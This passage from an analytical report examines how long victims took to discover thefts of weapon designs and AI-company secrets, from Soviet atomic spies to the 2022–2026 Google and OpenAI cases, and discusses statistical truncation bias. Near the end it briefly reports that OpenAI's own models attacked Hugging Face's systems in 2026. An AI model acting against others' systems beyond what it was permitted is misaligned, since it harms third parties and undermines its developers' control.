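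| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-35, earliest break-ins | late 2006 or 2007 | probably 2007 | months | April 2009 |
| C-17 files from Boeing | by 2 February 2010 | early 2013 to summer 2014 | about 3 to 4½ years | July 2014 |
| Attack on Lockheed | none, according to the company | 21 May 2011 | none | 28 May 2011 |
| Australian subcontractor | about the end of July 2016 | November 2016 | about 3 months | October 2017 |

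Boeing had far more money for security than the Australian firm, yet the theft from Boeing went undiscovered for at least 12 times as long. The main difference seems to be that an outsider happened to notice the Australian theft almost at once.

### How quickly companies notice intrusions now

Most recent figures measure dwell time, which runs from when an intruder enters a network to when someone detects him. The discovery lag starts later, when he first copies something. For the Australian firm, dwell time was about two weeks longer than the discovery lag.

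Attackers went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, based the figure on the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, down from 43% in 2024, and the attackers told them in the other 14%.

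Victims tend to learn of an intrusion later when an outsider tells them than when they discover it themselves. An article on longform.social about Mandiant's results gives a median dwell time of 25 days when an outsider raised the alarm and nine days when the victim did. Outsiders are left to find the intrusions that the victim's own defences missed, so the difference does not mean that outsiders are slow.

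Mandiant's figure of two weeks is not comparable with Boeing's three years or more, because many of Mandiant's cases involve criminals who want the victim to know about them. In a ransomware attack, the criminal encrypts the victim's files and demands money to unlock them, so he has to reveal himself. In 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker. A spy benefits from staying hidden, because every extra month gives him more to copy.

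The quick cases lower the median. Suppose 100 intrusions are ordered from the shortest dwell time to the longest, so that the median falls between the 50th and the 51st. According to the same article, about 13 of them would involve ransomware. If those were the 13 shortest, removing them would leave 87, and the new median would be the 57th intrusion in the original order, which is the most that ransomware alone could move it. Other crimes that victims notice quickly, such as threats to publish stolen data, probably account for much of the remaining difference between the overall median and the median for spies.

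Mandiant's median for espionage alone was 122 days, or about four months, which is close to the Australian case and almost nine times the overall median. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) contrasts criminals who want immediate results with spies who try to stay hidden as long as possible. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers Mandiant tracked in 2025, twice their share in 2024, which may be one reason the overall median went up.

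Some intruders go undetected for much longer than four months. In 2025 Mandiant investigated a series of intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets an attacker return to a network at will. Google linked the campaign to China. The intruders had been inside for an average of 393 days, or about 13 months. A few very long cases can raise an average more than a median, so the typical victim may have found out somewhat sooner. American officials said that the attacks had hit dozens of organizations and went back at least three years, according to CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware*.

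BRICKSTORM's users went undetected for so long partly because they put their program on the specialized equipment that connects a network to the outside world. The detection software that companies install on laptops and ordinary servers usually cannot run on that equipment. Some intruders also use stolen passwords and the system's own tools, which makes them look like administrators doing their jobs.

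Many companies keep their logs for 90 days, so the records of a break-in may be gone by the time the victim notices it. A company that discovers an intruder after 393 days has no logs from the first 303, and may not be able to work out how the intruder got in or what he took in that time. Mandiant warns that such a company may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so.

The average could also change as more victims come forward. When Google described the campaign in September 2025, it expected companies to keep finding traces of it for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. An intrusion that began before the announcement and was found two years after it would have lasted more than two years.

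## The delays compared, and the thefts that never came to light

The table puts sixteen thefts in order of first loss. For Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass the third column gives the date of identification.

| Case | First loss | Confirmation | Lag | Who noticed | By what means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuchs, first British material | September 1941 | August 1949 | just under 8 years | American codebreakers | decoded cables |
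| Hall, report on Los Alamos | October or November 1944 | by August 1950 | under 6 years | American codebreakers | decoded cables |
| Seborer, Los Alamos material | December 1944 at the earliest | November 1955 | up to 10 years 11 months | an FBI informant | a lawyer's remarks |
| Rosenberg, proximity fuze | December 1944 | by March 1951 | up to 6 years 3 months | his brother-in-law | testimony in court |
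| Greenglass, first material | winter of 1944–45 | June 1950 | about 5½ years | his courier | a confession |
| Fuchs, implosion design | by April 1945 | August 1949 | at least 4 years 4 months | American codebreakers | decoded cables |
| Nunn May, research in Canada | 1945 | September 1945 | months | a Soviet cipher clerk | defection with documents |
| Norwood, papers on the bomb project | 1945 | 1992 | about 47 years | a KGB archivist | notes copied from files |
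| ACE, aircraft and engines | 1967 or later | 1992 | up to 25 years | the same archivist | notes copied from files |
| Directorate T's whole programme | 1970 | summer 1981 | about 11 years | a KGB engineer | documents passed to France |
| Tolkachev, Soviet aircraft electronics | December 1977 | by June 1985 | up to 7½ years | probably a former CIA officer | a tip to the KGB |
| Bell, radar and missile reports | 1978 | June 1981 | 2½ to 3½ years | a Polish intelligence officer | a tip to the CIA |
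| W88 warhead | probably 1984–1988 | September 1995 | about 7 to 11 years | a Chinese walk-in | a Chinese document |
| F-35, earliest break-ins | late 2006 or 2007 | probably 2007 | months | probably the Air Force | not public |
| C-17 files from Boeing | by February 2010 | early 2013 to summer 2014 | about 3 to 4½ years | Boeing or the FBI | not public |
| Australian subcontractor | about the end of July 2016 | November 2016 | about 3 months | an unnamed organization | a tip to the government |

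The delays ranged from three months to 47 years, with a median of about six years. We have no evidence that guards or network staff at the place that lost the design were the first to notice in any of these cases, though the question is open for the F-35 and the C-17. Nearly all the alarms came from people who had some knowledge of the thief's side.

Most of the discoveries also depended on luck, such as a printer's mistake, a clerk's recall to Moscow or a lawyer's worry about missing friends. The sixteen rows provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only eleven separate discoveries. Five rows come from the decoded cables and the confessions that followed, which count as one discovery, and two come from the archivist's notes, which count as another.

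### Why recent thefts look quick

The three thefts since 2006 were all discovered in under five years. Victims may have become faster at discovering thefts, but the table would look like this even if they hadn't, because it leaves out thefts that are still undiscovered. If another theft in 2010 takes as long to discover as ACE's did, it will come to light in 2035, so a table made in 2026 can't include it.

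This is selection bias, an error caused by studying cases that are not typical of all cases. Here it takes the form of right truncation, which the Seborer case illustrated. A recent theft can enter the data only if the victim discovered it soon after it happened.

The size of the effect follows from a short formula. Let f(t) be the density of the true lags, meaning how common a lag of t years is among all thefts, including those nobody has discovered yet. Let F(a) be the share of thefts that victims discover within a years. Among the discovered thefts that took place a years ago, a lag of t has the density

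f(t) / F(a), for t no greater than a,

and lags longer than a do not occur at all. Dividing by F(a) makes the short lags add up to 100%, as if they were the only ones.

Suppose that every undiscovered theft has the same small chance of coming to light each year, which is a fair first guess if discovery depends mostly on accidents. The lags then follow an exponential distribution. If the true mean is ten years, the share of thefts discovered by age a is F(a) = 1 − e^(−a/10), so victims will have discovered 39% of the thefts that are five years old. Lags under five years are about two and a half times as common among those discovered thefts as among all thefts (1 ÷ 0.39).

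| Age of the thefts | Share discovered so far | Average lag of the discovered ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 18% | 1.0 years |
| 5 years | 39% | 2.3 years |
| 10 years | 63% | 4.2 years |
| 20 years | 86% | 6.9 years |
| 50 years | 99% | 9.7 years |

Victims are equally good at detecting thefts in every row of this table, but someone who compared the discovered thefts from 20 years ago with those from five years ago would think the average delay had fallen by two-thirds.

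If the thefts are spread evenly over the past 20 years, the share still undiscovered is the average of e^(−a/10) as a goes from 0 to 20, which is (10/20) × (1 − e^(−2)), or 43%. The average lag of the other 57% is the sum of their lags divided by their number. For thefts of age a, the discovered lags add up to 10 − (a + 10)e^(−a/10) years per theft committed, which averages 2.7 over the whole 20 years. Dividing that by 0.57 gives an average lag of 4.8 years for the discovered thefts, compared with a true mean of ten.

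The same calculation with other true means gives a more discouraging result.

| True mean lag | Still undiscovered after 20 years of thefts | Average lag of the discovered ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 15% | 2.5 years |
| 10 years | 43% | 4.8 years |
| 30 years | 73% | 6.0 years |
| 100 years | 91% | 6.4 years |

In this model, when the true mean rises tenfold, from ten years to 100, the observed average rises by only about a third. That average can never exceed 6.7 years, a third of the 20-year window. An observed average of six years could therefore correspond to a true mean of 30 years, and anyone comparing two kinds of theft by their observed averages could easily miss a large difference.

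Klehr and Haynes point out that until 1995 the public knew of only two Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs and Greenglass. Hall's name came out that year and Seborer's in 2019. An average lag calculated for the laboratory in 1990 would have been about five years, counting Fuchs from the implosion design. With all four spies, it is between six and seven. The later additions took longer to become public partly because governments kept them secret for so long. A theft can enter a public table only after someone discloses it, so the relevant period runs from the first loss to disclosure.

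Grouping thefts by the year of discovery avoids much of the problem, because a theft discovered this year may have happened at any time in the past. Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage uses this grouping. But the method is accurate only if the number of thefts per year is steady. If thefts have been growing by about 10% a year, recent ones make up too large a share of this year's discoveries, and a true mean delay of ten years looks like five. No grouping can include thefts that nobody ever discovers.

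### What discovered cases cannot reveal

Statisticians worked on the same problem during the AIDS epidemic. Researchers wanted to know how long the disease took to develop after infection. For patients who had caught the virus from a blood transfusion, the date of the transfusion gave the date of infection. But Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988) explained in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* that nobody knew how many people transfusions had infected. Researchers had data only on those who had fallen ill within a certain period.

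The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software that accompanies a 2019 paper by Vakulenko-Lagun, Mandel and Betensky, uses one such set of patients, all of whom had developed AIDS by 30 June 1986. The earliest infection in the part of the data it analyses dates from January 1983. The longest observable delay between infection and AIDS was therefore three and a half years, although AIDS can take longer than that to develop.

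Lagakos and colleagues treated the process in reverse time. Applied to thefts, their method starts with the longest lag that could appear in the data and works down. At each lag t, the analyst takes the thefts that are at least t years old and were discovered within t years, calculates the fraction with a lag of exactly t, and subtracts it from one. Multiplying the results for all lags longer than t gives F(t) divided by F at the longest possible lag. This corrects the proportions of short and medium lags, so an analyst with enough cases could undo much of the distortion in the worked example.

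The lags of discovered thefts cannot be used to estimate F at the longest possible lag, which is the share of all thefts that victims discover within the window. In one hypothetical world, every theft eventually comes to light, with a mean lag of ten years. In a second, half of all thefts never come to light, and the rest have the same distribution of lags as in the first. After 20 years, 43% of thefts are undiscovered in the first world and 72% in the second, yet the discovered thefts have the same lags in both, averaging 4.8 years. If p is the share of thefts that can ever come to light, the density of the observed lags is p·f(t) ÷ p·F(a). Because p cancels out, collecting more discovered cases does not help.

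The software guide makes the same point about AIDS: the data cannot show whether some delays are too long to have appeared, so any assumption about them has to come from knowledge of the subject. An analyst can, however, try several guesses. The guide compares how fast two age groups developed the disease, and its estimate of the ratio between their rates rises from 3.2 to 7.7 as the assumed share of missing long delays in one group goes from zero to 55%. An honest estimate of undiscovered thefts would also have to be a range, and probably a wide one.

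Undiscovered thefts may also differ from discovered ones in how skilled the spies were. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, collected 139 cases of Americans officially charged with spying and were amazed at how clumsy many of them had been. One man told a stranger in a bar that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets, and the stranger was an off-duty policeman. Another threw a package of classified material over the wall of the Soviet embassy with a note asking for money, but the Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department. Taylor and Snow worried that a skilled spy might be very hard to catch.

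Even a moderate difference in how careful thieves are would make the known cases unrepresentative. Suppose half of all thieves are careless, with a mean lag of five years before discovery, and half are careful, with a mean of 50. Among thefts that are 20 years old, victims will have discovered 98% of the careless ones and 33% of the careful ones. Careless thieves then make up three-quarters of the known thieves but only 3% of the unknown ones, so a study of only the known thieves would make thieves seem more careless than they are.

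### Biases towards long delays

On the other hand, the table probably overrepresents very long lags, because some of its cases come from books about famous spies. Writers choose cases with a good story, and a spy who lasted for decades makes a better one than a spy the FBI arrested in a week. Taylor and Snow found several books on each of the most famous American spies, including John Walker, who betrayed the Navy's codes for about 20 years, but little more than one or two short newspaper articles on many others.

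The table also leaves out failed attempts. Since 1976, at least 16 of the spies in Taylor and Snow's database had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. In each case the FBI found out, sent someone to meet the seller, bought what he had and arrested him. Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer who worked on radar that is hard to detect, tried to sell documents for $25,000 to an FBI agent he took for a KGB officer. The Soviets got nothing, so there was no lag to measure. A fair account of how well countries protect their designs would also have to count the thefts they prevented.

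Officials may keep other quick discoveries secret. A counterintelligence service that discovers a spy early may feed him false material or quietly dismiss him, without revealing what it knows to the other side. How often this happens is uncertain, but hidden cases do exist. According to a 2002 study by the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, quoted by History News Network, government records include more cases of espionage than the study could describe.

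Secrecy also hides thefts that took years to discover. Taylor and Snow left out several early spies because the government had considered their prosecution too sensitive. One was William Weisband, the Soviet agent among the American codebreakers, who went undiscovered for more than five years. Hall and Seborer, whose lags were about six and 11 years, would not qualify for the database either because they were never charged with spying. It is therefore hard to say whether the cases still in closed files would raise or lower the average.

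### Venona's unidentified cover names

A thief's records can reveal thefts that the victim missed. The decoded Soviet cables gave investigators an early look at such records. Haynes and Klehr, in their book on Venona, count 349 American citizens, immigrants and residents in the cables who had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Nearly 200 of them remained known only by cover names, including two sources on the atomic bomb called QUANTUM and PERS.

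The figure of more than half counts people the Americans failed to identify, so it does not mean that more than half of all design thefts went undiscovered. For each of these people, the Americans had a decoded message and knew that somebody had been helping the Soviets. In some cases they may also have known which secrets were gone. Many of the cover names belonged to people with no access to weapons, such as MOLE, who passed on diplomatic guidance about Europe.

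Investigators may also have caught some of the 200 by other means without connecting them to their cover names. Others were minor contacts. According to NSA's *Venona Story* (2019), most of the unidentified cover names in the KGB's New York cables appear three times or fewer, which is rarely enough for an investigator to identify someone.

That rarity suggests that some spies don't appear in the decoded cables at all. Suppose a KGB officer in New York mentioned a spy in three cables, and the codebreakers were as likely to read each one as any other cable the office sent that year. They could read 49% of New York's cables from 1944, so the chance of missing all three is 0.51³, or 13%. The chance rises to 61% for 1943, when they could read 15%, and to 95% for 1942, when they could read 1.8%. A spy active only in 1942 would almost certainly not be among the 349, even as a cover name.

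Two independent lists of spies can help to estimate how many are on neither, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a defector names 40 people and decoded cables reveal 60, with 20 on both lists. The defector named a third of the people in the cables. If he also named a third of the spies who aren't in the cables, the total is 40 × 60 ÷ 20, or 120. The two lists together contain 80 names, so 40 spies are on neither. This estimate will probably be too low, because the busiest and least careful spies tend to appear on both lists.

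At Los Alamos, nobody appears in both the readable cables and the informant's reports. Four names are far too few for a serious estimate of the total, but the lack of overlap gives no reason to be confident that there wasn't a fifth.

Many of the remaining cases went unsolved even decades later. The NSA kept working on the cables until 1980 because investigators were still following leads and hoped to identify more cover names. It stopped partly because the material was so old that investigations had become difficult. Researchers have since used extracts from the KGB's archives to identify some of the people in the cables. But the Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks and Venona Index Concordance* (2014), which indexes those extracts together with the cables, notes that many of the real identities are unknown.

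This history also counts against the assumption that the yearly chance of discovering a theft is constant. That chance probably falls as witnesses die and offices throw away their papers, then jumps when a government collapses or an archive opens. A theft that has stayed hidden for 30 years may well never be discovered.

Evidence from the thief's side can be false, too. In the early 1990s, memoirs by KGB officers described an unknown spy at Los Alamos called Perseus, and some researchers believed he existed. Klehr and Haynes concluded from the released cables that he was invented to protect Hall, who was still alive and whose spying was not yet public. A researcher who listed Perseus as an undiscovered spy would have counted Hall under a false description.

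### The Stasi's foreign-intelligence files

A complete list of the thief's agents would be a better measure of how many escaped detection than a partly decoded set of cables. If the list contained N agents and the victim had caught k of them before the list became available, the share that had escaped would be 1 − k/N. The collapse of East Germany in 1989 and 1990 came close to providing such a list for West Germany, the main foreign-intelligence target of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry.

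The surviving records make the count difficult. The best-known part is the Rosenholz files, which contain the foreign-intelligence arm's card index of people. According to Baltic Worlds, the cards now in the Stasi archive cover 133,000 West Germans and 24,000 West Berliners. These people interested the service for all sorts of reasons, and it often filed several of them under one number, so an agent's number could also appear on other people's cards. The name cards alone therefore cannot show who was an agent, although many people believe they can. Dividing the number of agents caught before 1990 by 157,000 would not give the share of agents who were caught.

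Most of the files behind the cards are gone. Officials were still shredding them in July 1990, according to Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2011), an account of a lecture by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs. The shredding could bias the count as well as shrink it. If officers destroyed the files of their active agents first, the surviving papers overrepresent agents whom West Germany had already caught, and the share who escaped will look too small.

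The number of criminal investigations is a rough substitute. A government answer published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, gives how many the federal prosecutor opened each year for treason and related offences.

| Year | Investigations opened |
| --- | --- |
| 1989 | 312 |
| 1990 | 601 |
| 1991 | 1,229 |
| 1992 | 1,737 |

At the 1989 rate, the prosecutor would have opened 936 cases over the next three years, but the actual number was 3,567. Such a jump is hard to explain unless West German counterintelligence had missed a great many people.

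It is much less clear how many of them were West German agents. The government gave these figures in answer to a question about former Stasi staff, and after reunification the prosecutor could investigate East German officers in the former East Germany. Many suspects will also have been innocent or have had no access to military secrets. In late 1991 members of parliament asked specifically about suspects from the old West Germany. According to another Bundestag paper, the government replied that 995 investigations were pending but did not separate westerners from easterners.

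The German figures are therefore good evidence that a well-funded service, facing a neighbour that spoke the same language, had many undiscovered spies. However, they don't give values for k or N, and we can't use them to correct the average lag in the table.

### How long American spies lasted

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) helps correct the bias towards famous cases because it has tried to record every publicly known American spy since 1947. The Pentagon founded it in 1986, after Walker's arrest. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, used its database to sort 209 offenders by when they began spying and how long they continued.

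| Began spying | Intercepted before passing anything | Spied for under a year | Spied for 1 to 4.9 years | Spied for 5 years or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–1979 | 6 (9%) | 14 (20%) | 23 (34%) | 25 (37%) |
| 1980–1989 | 29 (39%) | 10 (13%) | 16 (22%) | 19 (26%) |
| 1990–2015 | 19 (28%) | 14 (21%) | 22 (33%) | 12 (18%) |

Excluding the 54 spies whom the authorities intercepted, the remaining 155 lasted a median of between one and five years. That is shorter than the about six years in the table of thefts, which supports the suspicion that well-known cases took unusually long to discover.

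Part of the gap also arises because PERSEREC measures how long a person spied, and a thief may stop long before anyone notices. Seborer spent at most 14 months at Los Alamos, and the FBI took nearly 11 years to find out about his spying. Jeffrey Charlton retired from Lockheed in 1989 with a cache of classified papers on Navy stealth and anti-submarine programmes, and later tried to sell them to the FBI, unknowingly, for $100,000. By Herbig's categories he should count as intercepted, but he had taken the papers years before a court sentenced him in 1996.

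Herbig calls the fall in long espionage careers, from 37% to 26% to 18%, "a heartening finding for counterespionage". Much of the fall probably comes from how cases enter the data.

The first drop, in the 1980s, disappears if only spies who passed something on are counted. Among them, 40% of those who began before 1980 lasted at least five years (25 of 62), compared with 42% of those who began in the 1980s (19 of 45). The overall share fell because the authorities stopped many young servicemen at once in the 1980s, which added short careers to the total without shortening the others.

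The second drop still appears in this test, since only 12 of the 48 spies (25%) who began after 1989 and passed something on lasted five years. But right truncation would produce a drop even if nothing had changed. A spy who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and one who began in 2005 and was still spying in 2015 is not in the data. Suppose that careers were as long as before 1980, with 40% lasting five years or more, that their lengths followed an exponential distribution, and that starting dates were spread evenly from 1990 to 2015. Then 30% of the spies caught by the end of 2015, or about 14 of 48, would have lasted five years or more. Herbig counted 12, and a difference of two could easily be chance.

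The types of crime have also changed. In the first two groups, 94% and 95% of the offenders committed classic espionage, which means passing secrets to a foreign government. In the latest group 78% did, and the rest included people who leaked to the press. Victims learn of a leak as soon as a newspaper reports it, so a larger share of leakers would shorten the average career even if those spying for foreign governments lasted as long as before.

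Taylor and Snow found a similar improvement. Of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977, 23% were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38% from 1978 onwards. They credit much of this to a 1978 law that created a special court to approve electronic surveillance in national security cases. The court approved an average of 530 surveillance orders a year between 1980 and 1994, compared with 177 a year approved by attorneys general between 1965 and 1974. More wiretaps on embassies probably did catch more beginners, but they would not necessarily have done much to catch an established spy who never telephoned an embassy.

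Even the interception figures may overstate how often the authorities stop thefts of weapon designs. *Treason 101 by the Numbers*, an older summary of American cases, reports that the authorities caught 26% of offenders before they could do any damage. The rate was 37% for military personnel but 17% for civilians, and the engineers and scientists who work on new weapons are mostly civilians.

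## How quickly AI companies have noticed breaches so far

AI companies have held secrets worth spying for only for a few years, so their record of detecting breaches is short. As of 5 December 2026, none of the best-documented breaches at these companies involved a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any, because a company might have missed such a theft or kept it secret.

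Stealing a model's weights differs from distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs and requires no copy of the weights. It also differs from a public leak, such as the one in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. Meta could see that leak as soon as anyone else could, but a thief who wanted to use a model quietly would not post it.

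In the breaches that are known, the targets were design documents, internal messages and conversations in a meeting room.

### Linwei Ding's uploads from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software for the chips in its AI data centres. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential documents to a personal Google account. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files, according to the indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024).

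The files included designs for two versions of the TPU, Google's AI chip, and for the software that divides work among thousands of chips. They could have helped someone build a data centre for training AI models, but did not include a trained model's weights.

Google first caught Ding over a later, smaller upload. On 2 December 2023 he copied more files to a second personal account, and security staff noticed within six days. There were 66 files, according to The Wire China's report on the testimony at his trial. Some contained information about Google employees, so the staff worried that Ding was about to change jobs and poach his colleagues.

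Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned Ding by video at 9 a.m. California time on 8 December. Ding was in a dark room in China, where it was 1 a.m. He said he had taken the files as evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave Google. Fuller had him sign a statement that he had deleted everything, then closed the case.

Ding had in fact founded a company in Shanghai. Two weeks before the call, he had pitched it to investors in Beijing and promised on a slide to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. The next day, the organizer, an investment firm called MiraclePlus, published an account of the event that mentioned his work at Google.

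Around 29 December, an unknown person outside Google told the company about the presentation. Security staff cut off Ding's access about an hour later, went through his network history and found the uploads, which had begun just over 19 months earlier, in May 2022. Ding had already resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

Google went to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched Ding's house the next morning. The theft became public on 6 March, when the authorities arrested him and unsealed the indictment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. Google had discovered the theft about ten weeks earlier.

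### Why nobody read the logs

Google had been recording the evidence for the whole 19 months. On 19 August 2023, Ding uploaded a product video for MiraclePlus to his personal account. Prosecutors said the technology in the video was Google's. Three days later, activity logs from his work computer recorded a MiraclePlus executive viewing the video, but Google didn't investigate until more than four months after that.

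Part of the reason is the amount of data. Google's security staff testified that the software tracking uploads and downloads records six million events a day. If each of Ding's 500 files counted as one event, they made up about one event in four million between his first upload and his last. A hypothetical rule that caught every one of them and wrongly flagged only one harmless event in 10,000 would still produce about 600 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 400 would concern Ding.

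Monitoring software looks for signs that a document is confidential, and Ding had removed them. He pasted text and screenshots into the notes application on his laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Matt Linton, who helped investigate him, testified that this removed details the software relied on, such as the author's name and the internal folder a document came from. This method would not work on a model's weights, which cannot be pasted into a notes application.

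Counting each employee's uploads might have worked better than checking each file. Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day, which should look odd even if every file seems harmless.

Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that Google also compares where an employee's badge opens a door with where the employee's computer connects, and alerts its security team if the two differ. In December 2023 an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office in California while Ding's laptop was in China, and according to The Wire China, Google failed to flag the discrepancy. The intern testified that it was not uncommon for employees to swipe badges for one another after Google began requiring people to come to the office. If that is right, mismatches may have been common enough for staff to stop taking them seriously.

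Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's handling of insider threats "horrific". That criticism seems harsh for the first 18 months, when Ding was one of many thousands of employees and had disguised his files. It is fairer for December 2023, because on 8 December Fuller had a suspect's name and access to his records, but missed more than 500 earlier uploads and closed the case.

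A full search that day would have shortened the lag by only three weeks. But Google would then have discovered the theft itself, instead of depending on a stranger who happened to know about a presentation in Beijing and chose to report it before Ding's flight. The tip was so useful because it let investigators read one man's history almost at once, instead of searching through six million events a day.

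Investigators could read the logs of Ding's uploads only because Google had kept them. If Google had deleted its logs after 90 days, as many companies do, investigators looking on 29 December would have found no record of the uploads, which had ended in May. The FBI later found the files in Ding's account, but it needed a reason to search there.

Ding also tried to destroy evidence. The morning after Google suspended his access, he entered the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop before Google locked it, but the logs recorded the deletions.

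### The conviction and the August 2026 ruling

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. By then prosecutors were alleging that he had taken 105 trade secrets and uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found no sign that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. He wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" a wish to make money from the theft, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

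On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The ruling doesn't change how long the theft went undiscovered, but it does change what kind of theft the case is an example of. Ding was stealing for his own career, apparently without advice from a foreign intelligence service. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the documents to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

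Ding was a fairly clumsy thief with permission to read the documents, and he went undiscovered for 19 months at Google, one of the world's richest technology companies. A trained spy would probably have lasted longer, and would not have advertised his knowledge of Google's systems at a public event, as Ding did in Beijing. If Ding had kept quiet there, Google might never have reopened the case.

### The intruder in OpenAI's messages

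In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing people familiar with it. According to the newspaper, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, so the company took at most about four months to notice it. It is unclear from the newspaper's account how the company noticed. The executives decided against a public announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI.

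The public learned of the breach more than 14 months after OpenAI's staff did, and only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, had written to the board after the breach that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

A theft of weights is far more serious than a theft of messages, so not all of the executives' reasons for silence would apply to it. But weights are not customer information either, and a company embarrassed by losing them would have a stronger motive to say nothing. The case is one reason not to infer much from the lack of a public announcement.

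### The recorder behind the television

The shortest delay, about two days, came in 2026. On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

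The room had no camera at the time, but footage from elsewhere in the building showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer hired in July 2025, near it about half a dozen times that month. He had no authority to use the room. OpenAI added a camera, which recorded him entering the room on 5 October and checking behind the television, according to the FBI's account in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Investigators say a bag he left in another room contained his wallet and a second recorder.

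The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and the charge became public on 13 October, about 15 days after someone planted the device. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and a court has not yet decided whether he did. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* dates the planting to 5 October, which must be a mistake if staff had already found the recorder on 30 September.

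OpenAI's own people found the recorder quickly, whereas outsiders made nearly all of the earlier discoveries. But the recorder was visible to anyone who looked behind the television, and copying a file leaves no physical object to find.

It is much less certain what else Alfozan may have taken. OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. In November prosecutors alleged that he had also uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Both accounts may be right, because a company has many confidential files besides its weights and source code.

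Alfozan's lawyer replied that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not over. A judge released him on a $1 million bond, and on 25 November the government asked the court to revoke his release.

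If the allegation about the files is true, OpenAI took two days to discover the recorder but possibly much longer to discover the copying. Network logs normally record an upload to Dropbox, but they cannot record a photograph of a screen taken with a private phone.

OpenAI's statement of 13 October also came only 13 days after staff found the device. Google's investigators closed their case on Ding six days after his December upload, unaware of the hundreds of files he had taken earlier. Nothing suggests OpenAI has made the same mistake, but a company's first estimate of what an employee took is often too low.

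| Breach | First act | Company noticed | Who noticed first | Public learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ding, main uploads | 21 May 2022 | about 29 December 2023 | an unknown outsider | 6 March 2024 |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's messages | early 2023 | by April 2023 | unclear | July 2024 |
| Ding, last upload | 2 December 2023 | by 8 December 2023 | Google's security staff | 6 March 2024 |
| Recorder at OpenAI | about 28 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | OpenAI staff | 13 October 2026 |

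The delays range from two days to 19 months, but four rows from two companies are too few for a useful average.

### How long companies took to notice their own models' actions

In each of two incidents in 2026, a company's own models acted on other people's systems outside a test. No one stole anything from the companies involved, but the incidents give some further evidence about detection.

In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, detected an attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. OpenAI identified the source far faster than the FBI identified most of the spies mentioned in the Soviet cables, presumably because it could check its own records.

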